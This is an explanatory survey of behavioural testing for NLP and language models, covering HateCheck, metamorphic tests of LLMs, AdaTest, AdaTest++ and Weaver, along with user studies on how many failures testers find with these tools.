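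SiftNinja looks best in this table because it labelled nearly everything harmless and so passed most tests of harmless text. It detected only 9.0% of the hateful cases. Perspective detected 89.5% of the hateful cases and labelled 48.2% of the harmless ones correctly. A model's results on either kind of case therefore mean little without its results on the other.

The two BERT models have the same architecture but were least accurate on different groups, which suggests that their training data is one cause of the uneven accuracy. The first model was 34.9% accurate on cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. The second was least accurate on cases about disabled people, at 37.1%, while the first was 71.0% accurate on those cases.

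*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reran the tests and found that negation had become much less of a problem, but Llama-3 did even worse than the 2020 models on text that quotes hate in order to condemn it. A platform whose model makes this error would remove posts by people who object to abuse. Llama-3 also marked 59% of the abuse aimed at unprotected groups as hateful, perhaps including sentences like "Artists are parasites to our society." That is an error under the definition Röttger and colleagues use, which covers only protected groups, but it would be correct under a broader one.

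Researchers have since extended the tests to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) added ten, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia. In its Malay tests, models trained for the task still ranged from 100% accuracy on some tests to almost zero on others.

### Large language models and small changes

Many developers now give a general-purpose language model written instructions for a task instead of training a classifier. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. Most work like invariance tests, with changes such as typos and synonyms. They applied the relations to sentiment analysis, natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, and relation extraction, in which the model states how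 two people or things in a text are related. They sampled 1,000 inputs per task and ran 561,267 tests in all on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, an open model.

The models failed 18% of the tests on average. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The rate varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

Three of the researchers then examined 967 of the reported failures by hand and judged 62% of them real. The most common cause of false alarms was an altered input that had changed too much or too little. One test meant to add a plausible misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the program counted two answers as inconsistent when they agreed but were worded differently. Asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model might reply "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are right. The 62% figure suggests that the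 true failure rate is well below 18%, though it is not the share of real failures among all those reported, because the researchers sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation.

One of the 36 relations leaves the input unchanged and expects the same answer. The models failed it 10% of the time. Cho and colleagues also inserted extra words into about the same number of inputs, and the models failed 17% of the time. Much of the headline figure therefore probably comes from random variation in the answers and faulty comparisons between them, rather than from sensitivity to the change being tested. The researchers are less worried about randomness. They repeated about 99,000 failed tests until each had run ten times, and 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs. But only 28% failed in all ten. Any such study should subtract the failure rate for unchanged inputs as a baseline,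 or at least report it next to its other failure rates.

The study also measured how often metamorphic tests miss a wrong answer because the model is consistent. According to the datasets' labels, about 37% of the answers to the original inputs were wrong, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the model still satisfied the relation. The 37% is too high, because the comparison with the labels rejected many valid answers in relation extraction, where only 13% of the original answers matched. But the pattern is similar in the other tasks. On questions about a passage, 24% of the original answers were wrong according to the labels, and the tests flagged only about an eighth of those.

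*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on CheckList's capabilities in a much smaller study. The researchers altered 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions by hand, except for typos, which a script added. On the chat messages, the models were 86% to 94% accurate and passed 74% to 94% of the tests. Each test had 50 messages, so one message changes a score by two percentage points, and most of these differences could be due to chance.

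The results were clearer for negated questions. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received background information but no worked examples, it answered 47 of the 50 original questions correctly and passed only 32 of the 50 negation tests. GPT-4o also answered 47 correctly and passed 42 of the negation tests.

Some of the failures may not have been the models' fault. In negation tests, the answer should reverse or adjust appropriately, but one example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which should leave the answer as it was. If the test required a reversal, a model that answered correctly would have failed. In another example, GPT-4o changed its answer about seating every US Chief Justice on a Boeing 737 when the question specified female Chief Justices. Racharak and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias, but no woman had ever held that office, so the altered question has no sensible answer. Other failures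 are hard to dispute. For example, after the script misspelled "sclerosis", Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer about whether a military academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis.

### Easy questions in 2026

Current models make fewer such errors but still make some. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models averaged 86% for consistently right answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best of the five, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% and the lowest 80.5%. Some cheaper models were far less consistent, and one scored 18.6%.

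All five of the best models gave at least one correct answer in every family of four questions. Kelly and colleagues distinguish between lacking an ability and failing to use it consistently, and this result suggests that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently. It isn't conclusive, since a model that handles one variant may still be unable to handle another. By contrast, two of the paid sentiment services of 2019 failed every sentence with a late negation.

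These questions were also selected because models failed them. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models and then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if such a mistake would look absurd. The results therefore don't estimate how often models fail easy questions in general. The bias is probably smaller for newer models like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose mistakes weren't used to choose the questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that leading models fail. Any questions added that way will have the same bias.

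Most of the remaining errors occur in visual tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, so text templates would miss them. Letting the models reason for longer also helped much less on these tasks than on text and symbols.

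## How a language model proposes tests and a person steers it

Templates produce many sentences, but only in patterns that a tester thought of. AdaTest, the tool introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), has a language model do most of the writing. It gives the language model a few existing test cases, collects similar new ones and runs them on the target model. A person then picks out the good ones, which can serve as examples in the next round. A language model can write hundreds of test cases much faster than a person can. Many will be wrong or off topic, but a person can usually tell quickly whether a test case makes sense.

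### The testing loop

As in CheckList, each test case comes with an expectation about the output, which can simply rule out a particular label or word. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative, and a Portuguese translation of "The cake's icing" should not contain "cereja", the word for cherry.

Each test case also gets a failure score. The score can be pass or fail, but a continuous number, such as the probability that the target model assigns to the forbidden label, is more useful because it shows how close a passing test came to failing. The program can use this to guide its search even before it has found any failures.

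The person works in one topic at a time. A round goes like this:

1. The person opens a topic that contains a few test cases, all of which may pass.
2. The program chooses seven of them and writes them into a prompt as a list.
3. The proposer adds one item to the list. The program repeats this step separately for each proposal, typically 25 to 150 times.
4. The program runs the target model on every proposal and sorts the proposals by failure score, highest first.
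5. The person reads the top few, accepts those that are valid and belong to the topic, and ignores the rest. Some may go into a new subtopic.
6. The next round chooses its seven examples from the enlarged topic.

The language model that proposes tests never changes, so it can be steered only through the examples in its prompt. Because the program is more likely to pick examples with high failure scores, new proposals tend to resemble the test cases that came closest to failing. In one session, a person testing a sentiment classifier accepted a series of negative sentences that the classifier rated as increasingly likely to be positive. The probability was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 for "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good", and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

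Microsoft, where Ribeiro and Lundberg worked, gives a similar example in its account of AdaTest. A commercial model correctly labelled "I have never been happier" as positive. Starting from simple statements like this one, the loop quickly reached "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town", which the model labelled negative. Such errors are obvious once seen, but they are hard to find by hand because they occur only with very specific phrasings.

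### Choosing the seven examples

Ribeiro and Lundberg used GPT-3, a 2020 model that continues whatever text it receives. Seven examples were enough to establish what belonged in the topic, while more could have created strong patterns and made the proposals less varied. They also tried adding written instructions but found that a bare list of examples worked better. The program requests one new item at a time because long lists tend to drift towards a single subject.

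To choose the examples, the program ranks the saved test cases by a product of several factors, roughly

$$w_i = (s_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i) \times m_i \times k_i \times d_i$$

- $s_i$ is the failure score of test case $i$. The program adds random noise, $\sigma\varepsilon_i$, with a standard deviation equal to that of the scores, so that test cases with similar scores have similar chances.
- $m_i$ is very small for test cases outside the topic. It is also small for those in its subtopics, which the person has already explored.
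- $k_i$ lowers the weight of a test case at random, with a probability of 25%. Without it, one very strong early failure could lead every prompt.
- $d_i$ gets smaller the more a test case resembles one that the program has already chosen. The program measures this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

The program takes the test case with the highest weight, updates $d_i$ for the others, and repeats until it has seven. It then reverses the list so that the strongest example comes last, because language models give more weight to the end of a prompt.

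In the invented example below, none of the sentences should be labelled positive. Noise and random skipping are switched off, and $d_i$ is 1 minus the similarity.

| Test case (invented numbers) | Failure score | Similarity to first choice | Weight for second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I didn't think the soup was any good" | 0.90 | chosen first | |
| "I didn't think the pasta was any good" | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
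| "I can't say the staff were friendly" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "The room was not clean" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The staff sentence comes second, even though the pasta sentence has a much higher failure score. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the pasta sentence would rank above the soup sentence about 45% of the time, and the room sentence would rank above it only 3% of the time. The noise therefore varies which strong test cases are chosen and seldom causes a weak one to be chosen.

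Because of this randomness, the program can build several different prompts in one round and divide the proposals among them. A request for 100 proposals might use five prompts with 20 proposals each. AdaTest uses as many prompts as it can without increasing the amount of computation by more than half.

If a topic has few or no examples, the program takes some from nearby topics, puts the name of the original topic in front of each one, and prompts the proposer to continue under the new topic's name. The proposer can also suggest names for new topics. By alternating between generating topics and generating tests, a person can fill a whole branch of the tree without writing any tests by hand.

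### From passing seeds to failures

The paper's main example starts with CheckList template tests that Microsoft's sentiment service had already passed, such as "I am a black woman" and "I am an Asian man". Ribeiro and Lundberg put some of these tests into a topic called "Sensitive". The service should not label them negative, so the failure score was the probability of "negative".

One round of proposals was enough to find failures. For example, the service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. But the proposer also wrote "I am tired of being silenced", which got a high failure score because the service labelled it negative too. That label was correct, so the test's expectation was wrong.

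The way AdaTest builds its prompts makes this kind of mistake likely. When all the examples in a prompt have the same expectation, AdaTest omits the expectation and the proposer writes only a sentence. The new test case then takes on the topic's expectation. If that expectation doesn't fit the sentence, a person has to notice and reject the test case.

Sorting by failure score brings tests with wrong expectations to the top. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed tests have a wrong expectation and that the target model labels 95% of sentences correctly. It will fail about 4.5 of the 90 valid tests, and about 9.5 correct answers to the other 10 will be counted as failures, so about two thirds of the apparent failures will be false alarms. If the target model were right 99% of the time, more than 90% of the apparent failures would be false alarms. So unless proposers improve as well, the person has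 to reject a growing share of the apparent failures as target models get better.

In the example, the person ignored the invalid proposals and sorted the valid ones into two subtopics, "Racial" and "Immigration". The immigration tests, such as "I am an undocumented person", were only borderline failures. The person opened that subtopic and asked for more tests. The next round produced a stronger failure, "I am an undocumented new hire". It also produced "I can't keep living in fear", which is as clearly negative as the sentence about being silenced.

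A few more rounds turned up other sensitive subjects on which the service was confidently wrong. It labelled all of these as negative:

- "I opened a homeless shelter once."
- "I am a cancer survivor"
- "I am hard of hearing"

Many of these sentences contain a word that often appears in bad news, such as "homeless" or "cancer", which may have misled the service. If so, tests that use plain names of groups, as the template tests do, would miss the problem. A tester could easily write a template to catch it, but only after suspecting that such words matter.

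The saved test cases also helped test other services. Google's service immediately failed some in most of the topics. It passed all of those on immigration, but a single round of new proposals then found that it labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. Amazon's service passed the immigration topic even with Google's failures added, but one round again found related errors, such as on "I am a DREAMer" (a term for people brought to the United States illegally as children). A service can therefore pass every test case that the loop found for its competitors and still have the same kind of weakness, so a tester has to run the loop again on each new service to check.

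### The comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Ribeiro and Lundberg describe the loop as similar in spirit to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, explain the general procedure. From its current state $x$, the method proposes a candidate $x^*$ and accepts it with a certain probability. If moves in either direction are equally likely to be proposed, that probability can be

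$$A = \frac{\pi(x^*)}{\pi(x) + \pi(x^*)}$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution to sample from. The method accepts a candidate that is twice as probable as the current state two times in three, and one that is half as probable one time in three. After enough steps, it will have visited each state about as often as $\pi$ requires.

A person can take over the decision to accept a candidate. In one version that Harrison and colleagues tested, participants chose which of two colours better matched a word such as "lavender", and the chosen colour was paired with a new candidate in the next round. If people choose with the right probabilities, the chosen colours are a fair sample of what they mean by the word.

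AdaTest has the same two roles: the language model proposes candidates and the person accepts or rejects them. However, the program first sorts the candidates by failure score, and the person judges whether each one is valid and relevant instead of comparing it with a current state. The next proposals are based on seven of the test cases accepted so far, mostly those with the highest scores. The loop therefore keeps moving towards higher failure scores, whereas a true sampler regularly moves to less probable states. AdaTest's noise and random skipping restore a little of that movement. AdaTest also doesn't correct for the model being more likely to write some kinds of sentence than others.

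Because the loop is designed to find failures, the failure rate among its saved test cases doesn't show how often the target model fails in a topic. But finding failures doesn't require a fair sample. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, point out that it is enough if some series of proposals can lead from any test case in a topic to any other, because the loop will then eventually reach every region. That could take too long to be practical. They also note that a prompt with many examples keeps proposals on the subject, while a prompt with few examples lets them range more widely. Harrison and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for sampling with people, where small steps are slow to find the most probable regions and large steps make it hard to locate them precisely.

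### What AdaTest++ changed

People using AdaTest have to come up with the first examples. They can steer the language model only through the examples they supply, and they can't tell what it will treat as similar. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) that the program soon takes over the search. Their revised tool, AdaTest++, keeps the loop but gives people more control over it.

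The main addition is a box for plain-language requests, such as "Write sentences about friendship". It lets a tester start without examples, test a hunch immediately, and ask for subjects that the proposer covers too little.

AdaTest++ also keeps the topic tree always visible. In the original AdaTest, people moved through topics one level at a time, as in a file browser, because Ribeiro and Lundberg had found that displaying the whole tree became unmanageable as it grew. The tree display in AdaTest++ is more compact and shows how many test cases pass and fail in each topic. A tester can see that one topic has only three test cases, or that another has most of the failures, and decide where to go next.

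The third change is a "Not sure" label, next to "Pass" and "Fail". People often revise their idea of a task as they see more examples, so an early verdict may not match a later one. Some sentences have no agreed label. When the target model classified "She is an illegal immigrant." as negative, a tester in a later study could not decide whether that was an error. Instead of making the tester pass or fail such cases arbitrarily, AdaTest++ puts them in a separate folder, where the tester can look at them together and work out what the task should require.

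To find out what people should ask the proposer for, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers use an early version of the tool. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. Each tested a sentiment classifier, spending 20 minutes looking for failures from scratch and 20 minutes building on known failures. Three tested a general-purpose classifier, and three tested one for employee reviews.

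The experts often began with what they already knew about language models. One asked for stereotypes about religion, and another remembered research showing that models have trouble with negation. After finding a failure, they tried to explain it and then tested the explanation. For example, one expert found that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that a happy first half would outweigh an unhappy second half in other sentences too.

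Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five prompt forms, which testers can select from a menu and fill in.

| What the tester asks for | Example | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| A test case of a certain type or style about a certain feature | Stereotypes about religion | Covering a known area of risk |
| A test case with a certain phrase, type and example | Praise without openly positive words, like "She navigates competing interests" | Making a request that is hard to describe |
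| A test case that follows a sentence pattern | "The employee gives their best effort but {slightly negative attribute}" | Checking a guess about what causes a failure |
| Test cases similar to selected ones | A few failures that seem related | Controlling what the original loop imitates |
| A list of the types of test case in an area | Controversial topics on Reddit | Finding new topics |

The sentence pattern is like a CheckList template, except that the tester describes what belongs in the slot instead of preparing a word list. The proposer then writes phrases to fit the sentence. A phrase may change the correct label, so the tester has to read the results.

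More control also makes it easier for testers to look only for what they expect to find. In the later study, one tester asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons but did not ask for ordinary sentences about Mormons. Without those, the tester couldn't know whether merely mentioning Mormons caused the errors. Two others who suspected that a model was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it got right.

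### Widening the choice of topics

Plain-language requests help only if the tester can think of something to request, and people tend to keep searching near failures they have already found. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with Weaver, a tool that suggests what to test before anyone writes a test case.

The tester enters a seed concept, such as "online toxicity". Weaver then prompts a language model with questions about it, based on 25 relations from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. The questions cover types of online toxicity, its causes, consequences, motives, and so on. One answer might be "spreading misinformation", which a tester thinking only of racist insults could easily miss. Weaver repeats the questions for each answer, which gives about 500 concepts in two layers.

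Nobody wants to read through 500 concepts, so Weaver first shows ten. It looks for a set $S$ of ten that are relevant to the seed but different from one another, by trying to maximise

$$\sum_{\{i,j\} \subset S} \text{distance}(i,j) + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \text{relevance}(i)$$

The program computes the distance between two concepts from their embeddings. Relevance depends on the probability a small language model assigns to a sentence saying that the concept often occurs in the context of the seed. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between variety and relevance. Checking every possible set of ten would take too long, so the program starts with all the concepts and keeps removing the one that contributes least. The tester can expand any concept shown, add others by hand, and then use AdaTest's loop to write test cases for the ones that seem important.

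Yang and colleagues compared Weaver's lists with concepts that people had identified without Weaver for four tasks, an average of 144 per task. The lists contained 91% of these concepts. The missing ones were mostly very specific, such as "old photo", or combined two ideas, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. In a sample of the links between concepts, 81% were correct.

They then asked 20 graduate students to test how well ChatGPT could identify a writer's stance on feminism and on climate change. Each student used Weaver for one subject and a rebuilt version of AdaTest for the other. The students identified 58% more concepts worth testing with Weaver, and these covered 48% more groups of related concepts. Without it, they increasingly returned to groups they had already covered.

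Weaver broadened the search, but the students found about 11 failures per session with either tool. Yang and colleagues expect people with Weaver to find more in longer sessions, because those without it would run out of ideas, but they didn't test this. Some of the gain in concepts probably comes from convenience, since selecting a suggestion is quicker than thinking of a concept and typing it.

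Weaver also has gaps. Students who used it rarely tested sentences about women in science and technology, a subject that students without it often thought of. The results depend on the seed. A developer whose tool explains code first entered general seeds about summarising code and got generic concepts. The suggestions became useful only after the developer narrowed the seed to the difficulties novice programmers have with data visualisation code.

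Weaver partly automates the choice of what to test, but *AdaT$^2$* (2026) groups it with CheckList and AdaTest as tools in which human testers write, filter or label the expected behavior.

### The proposer's blind spots

The proposer doesn't need to know the right answers, because the person decides which answers are right. In one study, Rastogi and colleagues used GPT-3 to propose questions for a question-answering system that also ran on GPT-3, and the testers still found many wrong answers. But if the proposer rarely writes sentences in a certain dialect or about a certain way of life, the loop is unlikely to find failures there unless a person starts it in that direction.

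Switching to a different proposer may not solve the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to open-ended requests. The same phrases and ideas recurred both within one model's answers and across models. If proposers behave the same way, a hundred proposals could amount to a few ideas in different words, and another company's model might propose much the same ideas.

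That evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined its best-known example, in which metaphors about time reportedly fell into two groups, one about rivers and one about weaving. When they collected 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the rest contained dozens of other comparisons. They also found that the original study's measure rates 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that express different ideas as highly similar, simply because both respond to the same request. Pairs of the original answers were rated highly similar two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

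Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied. This is encouraging for AdaTest, which already varies its examples, and for the plain-language requests in AdaTest++. Neither study covered models that write test cases, so they don't show how much variety a tester loses.

A person can't always make up for what a language model tends to propose, because the proposals also influence what the person thinks of. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant, with optional suggestions from a language model. Of these students, 24 said the suggestions had led them to ideas they might not have had themselves. Six described the opposite effect, including one who began to write prompts in the same style as the suggestions. Testers who already have ideas could write them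 down before asking for proposals.

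## How many failures people find with these tools

In user studies of CheckList and AdaTest, testers found roughly three to ten times as many failures with these tools as they did unaided or with an older tool. But the studies are small, and the tools' developers ran most of them. What counts as one failure also differs between studies. In the CheckList study, it is a whole pattern that the target model gets wrong, while in the AdaTest studies it is a single test case.

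### How much the capability list helped

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people, eight from industry and ten from universities, all with at least the equivalent of a graduate course in language processing. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. The researchers told everyone to explore different capabilities of the model. Six participants got no further help, six got short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and the template software. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study did not cover invariance or directional tests.

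| Average per person | No help | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Test cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The last row counts tests whose failures the participant rated at least 3 on a five-point scale. A 3 meant a bug worth investigating and fixing, and a 5 meant that no model with the bug should be in production. Someone who had written none of the tests rated the same bugs and arrived at nearly identical totals, which suggests that participants didn't overrate their own discoveries.

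The list alone raised the number of serious bugs participants found by 3.3, and adding the templates raised it by only another 0.7. With six people per group and results that typically varied by one or two bugs within a group, chance could easily explain the difference of 0.7, but much less easily the difference of 3.3. Participants without the list tested only typos, vocabulary, synonyms and, occasionally, who does what to whom. Together, those with the list tested every capability. They wrote equivalents of almost all the minimum functionality tests the researchers had published for this task, and some the researchers had not thought of.

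Templates still helped in a way that the bug count hardly reflects. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that people without templates often chose the right concept, such as negation, but missed the failure because their examples were too similar. Five test cases are also too few to measure much, since a model that gets a fifth of such sentences wrong has about a one in three chance of getting all five right.

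The researchers also tried CheckList with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. This was a harder trial because the team already used public benchmarks, had built its own test sets for things like negation and emojis, and had fixed many problems that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the researchers explained the method without revealing their own tests. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20 with the researchers' help.

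Some of the team's ideas were new to the researchers. One test checked hashtags such as "#IHateYou", and another checked implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The team also suggested testing sentences whose sentiment depends on what people expect, such as a complaint that a room had no air conditioning. The team found many previously unknown bugs and said that CheckList had tested even negation more thoroughly than their own benchmark. But Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many bugs the team found, and nobody knows what the same team would have found in five more hours with its usual methods.

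### One classifier, five template writers

The result of a template test depends heavily on who writes the templates. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) used CheckList to test an in-house classifier for offensive content. The classifier had an F1 of about 80 out of 100 on a held-out set of 10,000 examples. Five annotators who knew language processing well worked separately, following the same written guidelines, and each wrote 18 to 25 templates.

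The classifier's failure rate was 38% on one annotator's test cases and 34%, 28%, 26% and 20% on the others'. Part of this spread arose because some annotators produced more cases for the harder capabilities. But the results for single capabilities varied even more. On one annotator's templates, the classifier failed 32% to 46% of negation cases, depending on the type of negation, and 6% of cases about unsafe content, such as how to make drugs. On another's, it failed under 3% of the negation cases and 28% of the unsafe ones. A developer who had hired only one of these two annotators would have had a different idea of what to repair.

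The researchers were mainly worried about offensive text that the classifier would miss, so all the templates were meant to produce offensive text. The tests therefore could not reveal harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

The annotators wrote five to seven templates an hour, and a full set took them between half a working day and two days. They found it hard to start from nothing, and without immediate results from the classifier, they could not tell which templates were worth extending. It was also unclear when to stop. Bhatt and colleagues note that people can always write more templates, and that a round without any useful bugs would not show that the model has none.

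They suggested that programs draft templates from a few examples and people check them, since checking a template is usually easier than inventing one. AdaTest, published the following year, divides the work similarly, but the program writes individual test cases instead of templates.

### Experts with AdaTest

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList's templates in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. Participants tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older language model used here to complete text, on two topics per model. Each participant spent eight minutes on every topic with each tool, trying to find as many failures as possible.

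To reduce bias, the researchers randomised the order of the tools, so practice should not have favoured either one. They also built a web interface for CheckList that matched AdaTest's and that immediately ran the target model on each test. Before counting failures, they removed invalid tests and near-duplicates.

Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, and the advantage was similar on all four topics. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, and the difference was a single test. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten participants.

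However, the set-up suited AdaTest. Participants received a topic and four passing test cases, which AdaTest's loop needs to start. Because the topic was fixed, they had no use for CheckList's capability list, the part that had helped most in the earlier study. Eight minutes is also a short time to design a template and fill its word lists. Removing near-duplicates was reasonable, but a template with 200 failing sentences might then count as little more than one failure. The fivefold gain therefore applies to short searches for differently worded failures within a topic that somebody else has chosen.

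Both sentiment topics were ones in which CheckList's own tests had found little wrong with Microsoft's service. Its failure rate had been 4% on a test that included clearly positive sentences and 0% on one with negated praise. Participants nevertheless found many failures in both:

| Sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|
| "I really like this place" | neutral |
| "Everything was freaking sensational" | negative |
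| "I didn't think the food was that good" | positive |
| "I couldn't wait to leave" | positive |

Small changes in wording determined whether the service made an error. It correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive, so a template in the past tense would have missed the error in the present tense. It also correctly labelled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but the label changed to positive when the customer added that they were sure they could find a better place.

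The new failures don't contradict the low failure rates, because a rate of 0% means that the service handled the wordings in that template, and the search then tried other wordings. Paid services also change over time, so some of the failures may not have existed when Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the service.

### Testers without technical training

AdaTest's largest reported gain comes from a study of 24 Americans of various ages and occupations, none with a background in programming or data science. Half called themselves progressive and half conservative. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked them to test Perspective, Google Jigsaw's model for detecting toxic comments, by finding acceptable political statements that it would mark as toxic. Each participant tested one topic of left-wing opinions and one of right-wing opinions.

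For each topic, participants first spent five minutes writing statements by hand in an improved version of Dynabench, a platform on which people try to write examples that fool a model. This version updated the prediction with every keystroke, so participants could quickly see whether a change in wording brought them closer to a failure. They then spent ten minutes with AdaTest and found failures about ten times as fast.

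Participants always used AdaTest second, so some of this tenfold gain may be due to practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice can account for a factor of at most 2.5, which is how much participants improved between their first and second topics with the older interface. That would leave a gain of at least fourfold.

They call this limit loose, and it probably is too high, because by the second topic participants had also used AdaTest for ten minutes and could have learned from its proposals. But it might also be too low, because the 2.5 measures how much practice helped on a new topic, whereas in the AdaTest session participants continued with a topic they had just spent five minutes exploring. Randomizing the order, as in the study of experts, would have avoided the problem. Recent work still has this problem. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which presents a tool for varying test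 prompts by persona, 11 practitioners started with about ten minutes without the tool and ended with about 30 minutes with the full version.

The study also used the political topics to check whether people can write valid tests on behalf of others. Participants were supposed to write only statements they would feel comfortable posting online. For the topic that did not match their own politics, they had to imagine what someone on the other side would post. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves posting statements like the failures found for their own side. They accepted tests by people from their own side twice as often as tests by people from the other side.

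Six judges are too few to measure the size of this difference precisely, and political opinions may be unusually easy to caricature. Still, a raw count of failures doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of test. Developers who imagine what other groups would write may find many failures using text that those groups would not recognise as their own words. Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that it may be important to recruit testers from the groups that a model could affect. Recruiting them is more practical if they don't need technical skills.

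### Single testers and product teams

Ribeiro and Lundberg also asked one bilingual speaker without a technical background to test two commercial systems. The speaker spent 20 minutes on each system, splitting the time between AdaTest and an interface like Dynabench.

One system translated English into Portuguese, in which many nouns and adjectives have masculine and feminine forms. The tester looked for mistakes such as calling someone's wife a doctor in the masculine form, and found 32 failures with AdaTest and 4 without it. Without AdaTest, the tester combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and professions, as in "My mom is a doctor". The failures found with AdaTest involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend".

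The other system labelled the names in a text by type, and the tester looked for names that it wrongly labelled as people. The tester found 16 such failures with AdaTest and none alone. The failures involved the names of organisations, products and animals, such as a dog called Nathan. These gaps are large, but they come from one person, who may have been unusually short of ideas or unusually good at using suggestions.

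Two product teams also tried AdaTest on models they had already tested. One team's model matched text to videos and had been through several external reviews. In a single short session, the team found new problems, including gender bias. The other team was building a model to recognise sentences that assign a task, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". That team had used CheckList to find failures and GPT-3, which AdaTest also uses to propose tests, to write training examples.

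After a five-minute demonstration, two members of the second team tested the model for an hour. They found many new failures, including some of a kind they thought they had fixed, such as mistaking "John will wait for the decision" for a task. They had also used CheckList to test that changing a name made no difference, but had never tried replacing the name with "I". With AdaTest, they found that the model failed on this change.

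The second case is more informative than most because the team already had both a template tool and the language model, so the loop that connects them may have helped find the failures. But neither report counts the failures, and an extra hour of testing by any method might also have found some.

### Practitioners with AdaTest++

Rastogi and colleagues had six practitioners at a large technology company test with AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each, after a ten-minute video and five minutes of supervised practice. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment service, starting with 13 topics, such as age and body type, and some known failures. The other three looked for false answers from a GPT-3 question-answering bot, starting with only two examples.

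| Average per person | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases saved as failures | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Test cases saved as passes | 24 | 21.3 |
| Test cases marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Share of failures from the proposer | 80% | 64% |

Rastogi and colleagues report that participants found 0.83 failures per minute, half the rate at which they saved test cases (1.67 per minute). The averages in the table give a slightly lower rate of 0.79 failures per minute.

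The proposer accounted for a large share of the failures, so people used it heavily. It is unclear how many failures it added, because no group worked without it and reading proposals left participants less time to write their own test cases. In the question-answering task, participants with more experience of language models found more failures, but there were only three participants, and that order would occur by chance one time in six. The sentiment task showed no such pattern.

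Rastogi and colleagues compare their rate with 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest in earlier studies. The CheckList figures presumably come from the eight-minute sessions in the AdaTest study, because the rate in CheckList's own study was much lower, at 6.2 serious bugs in two hours, or one every 19 minutes. Rastogi and colleagues point out that testers in the earlier studies had an easier job because they were given a specific topic and a set of starting tests. The similar rates therefore don't show whether the changes in AdaTest++ helped. Rastogi and colleagues call for quantitative research to measure the benefit of each new feature.

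### A larger controlled study from 2026

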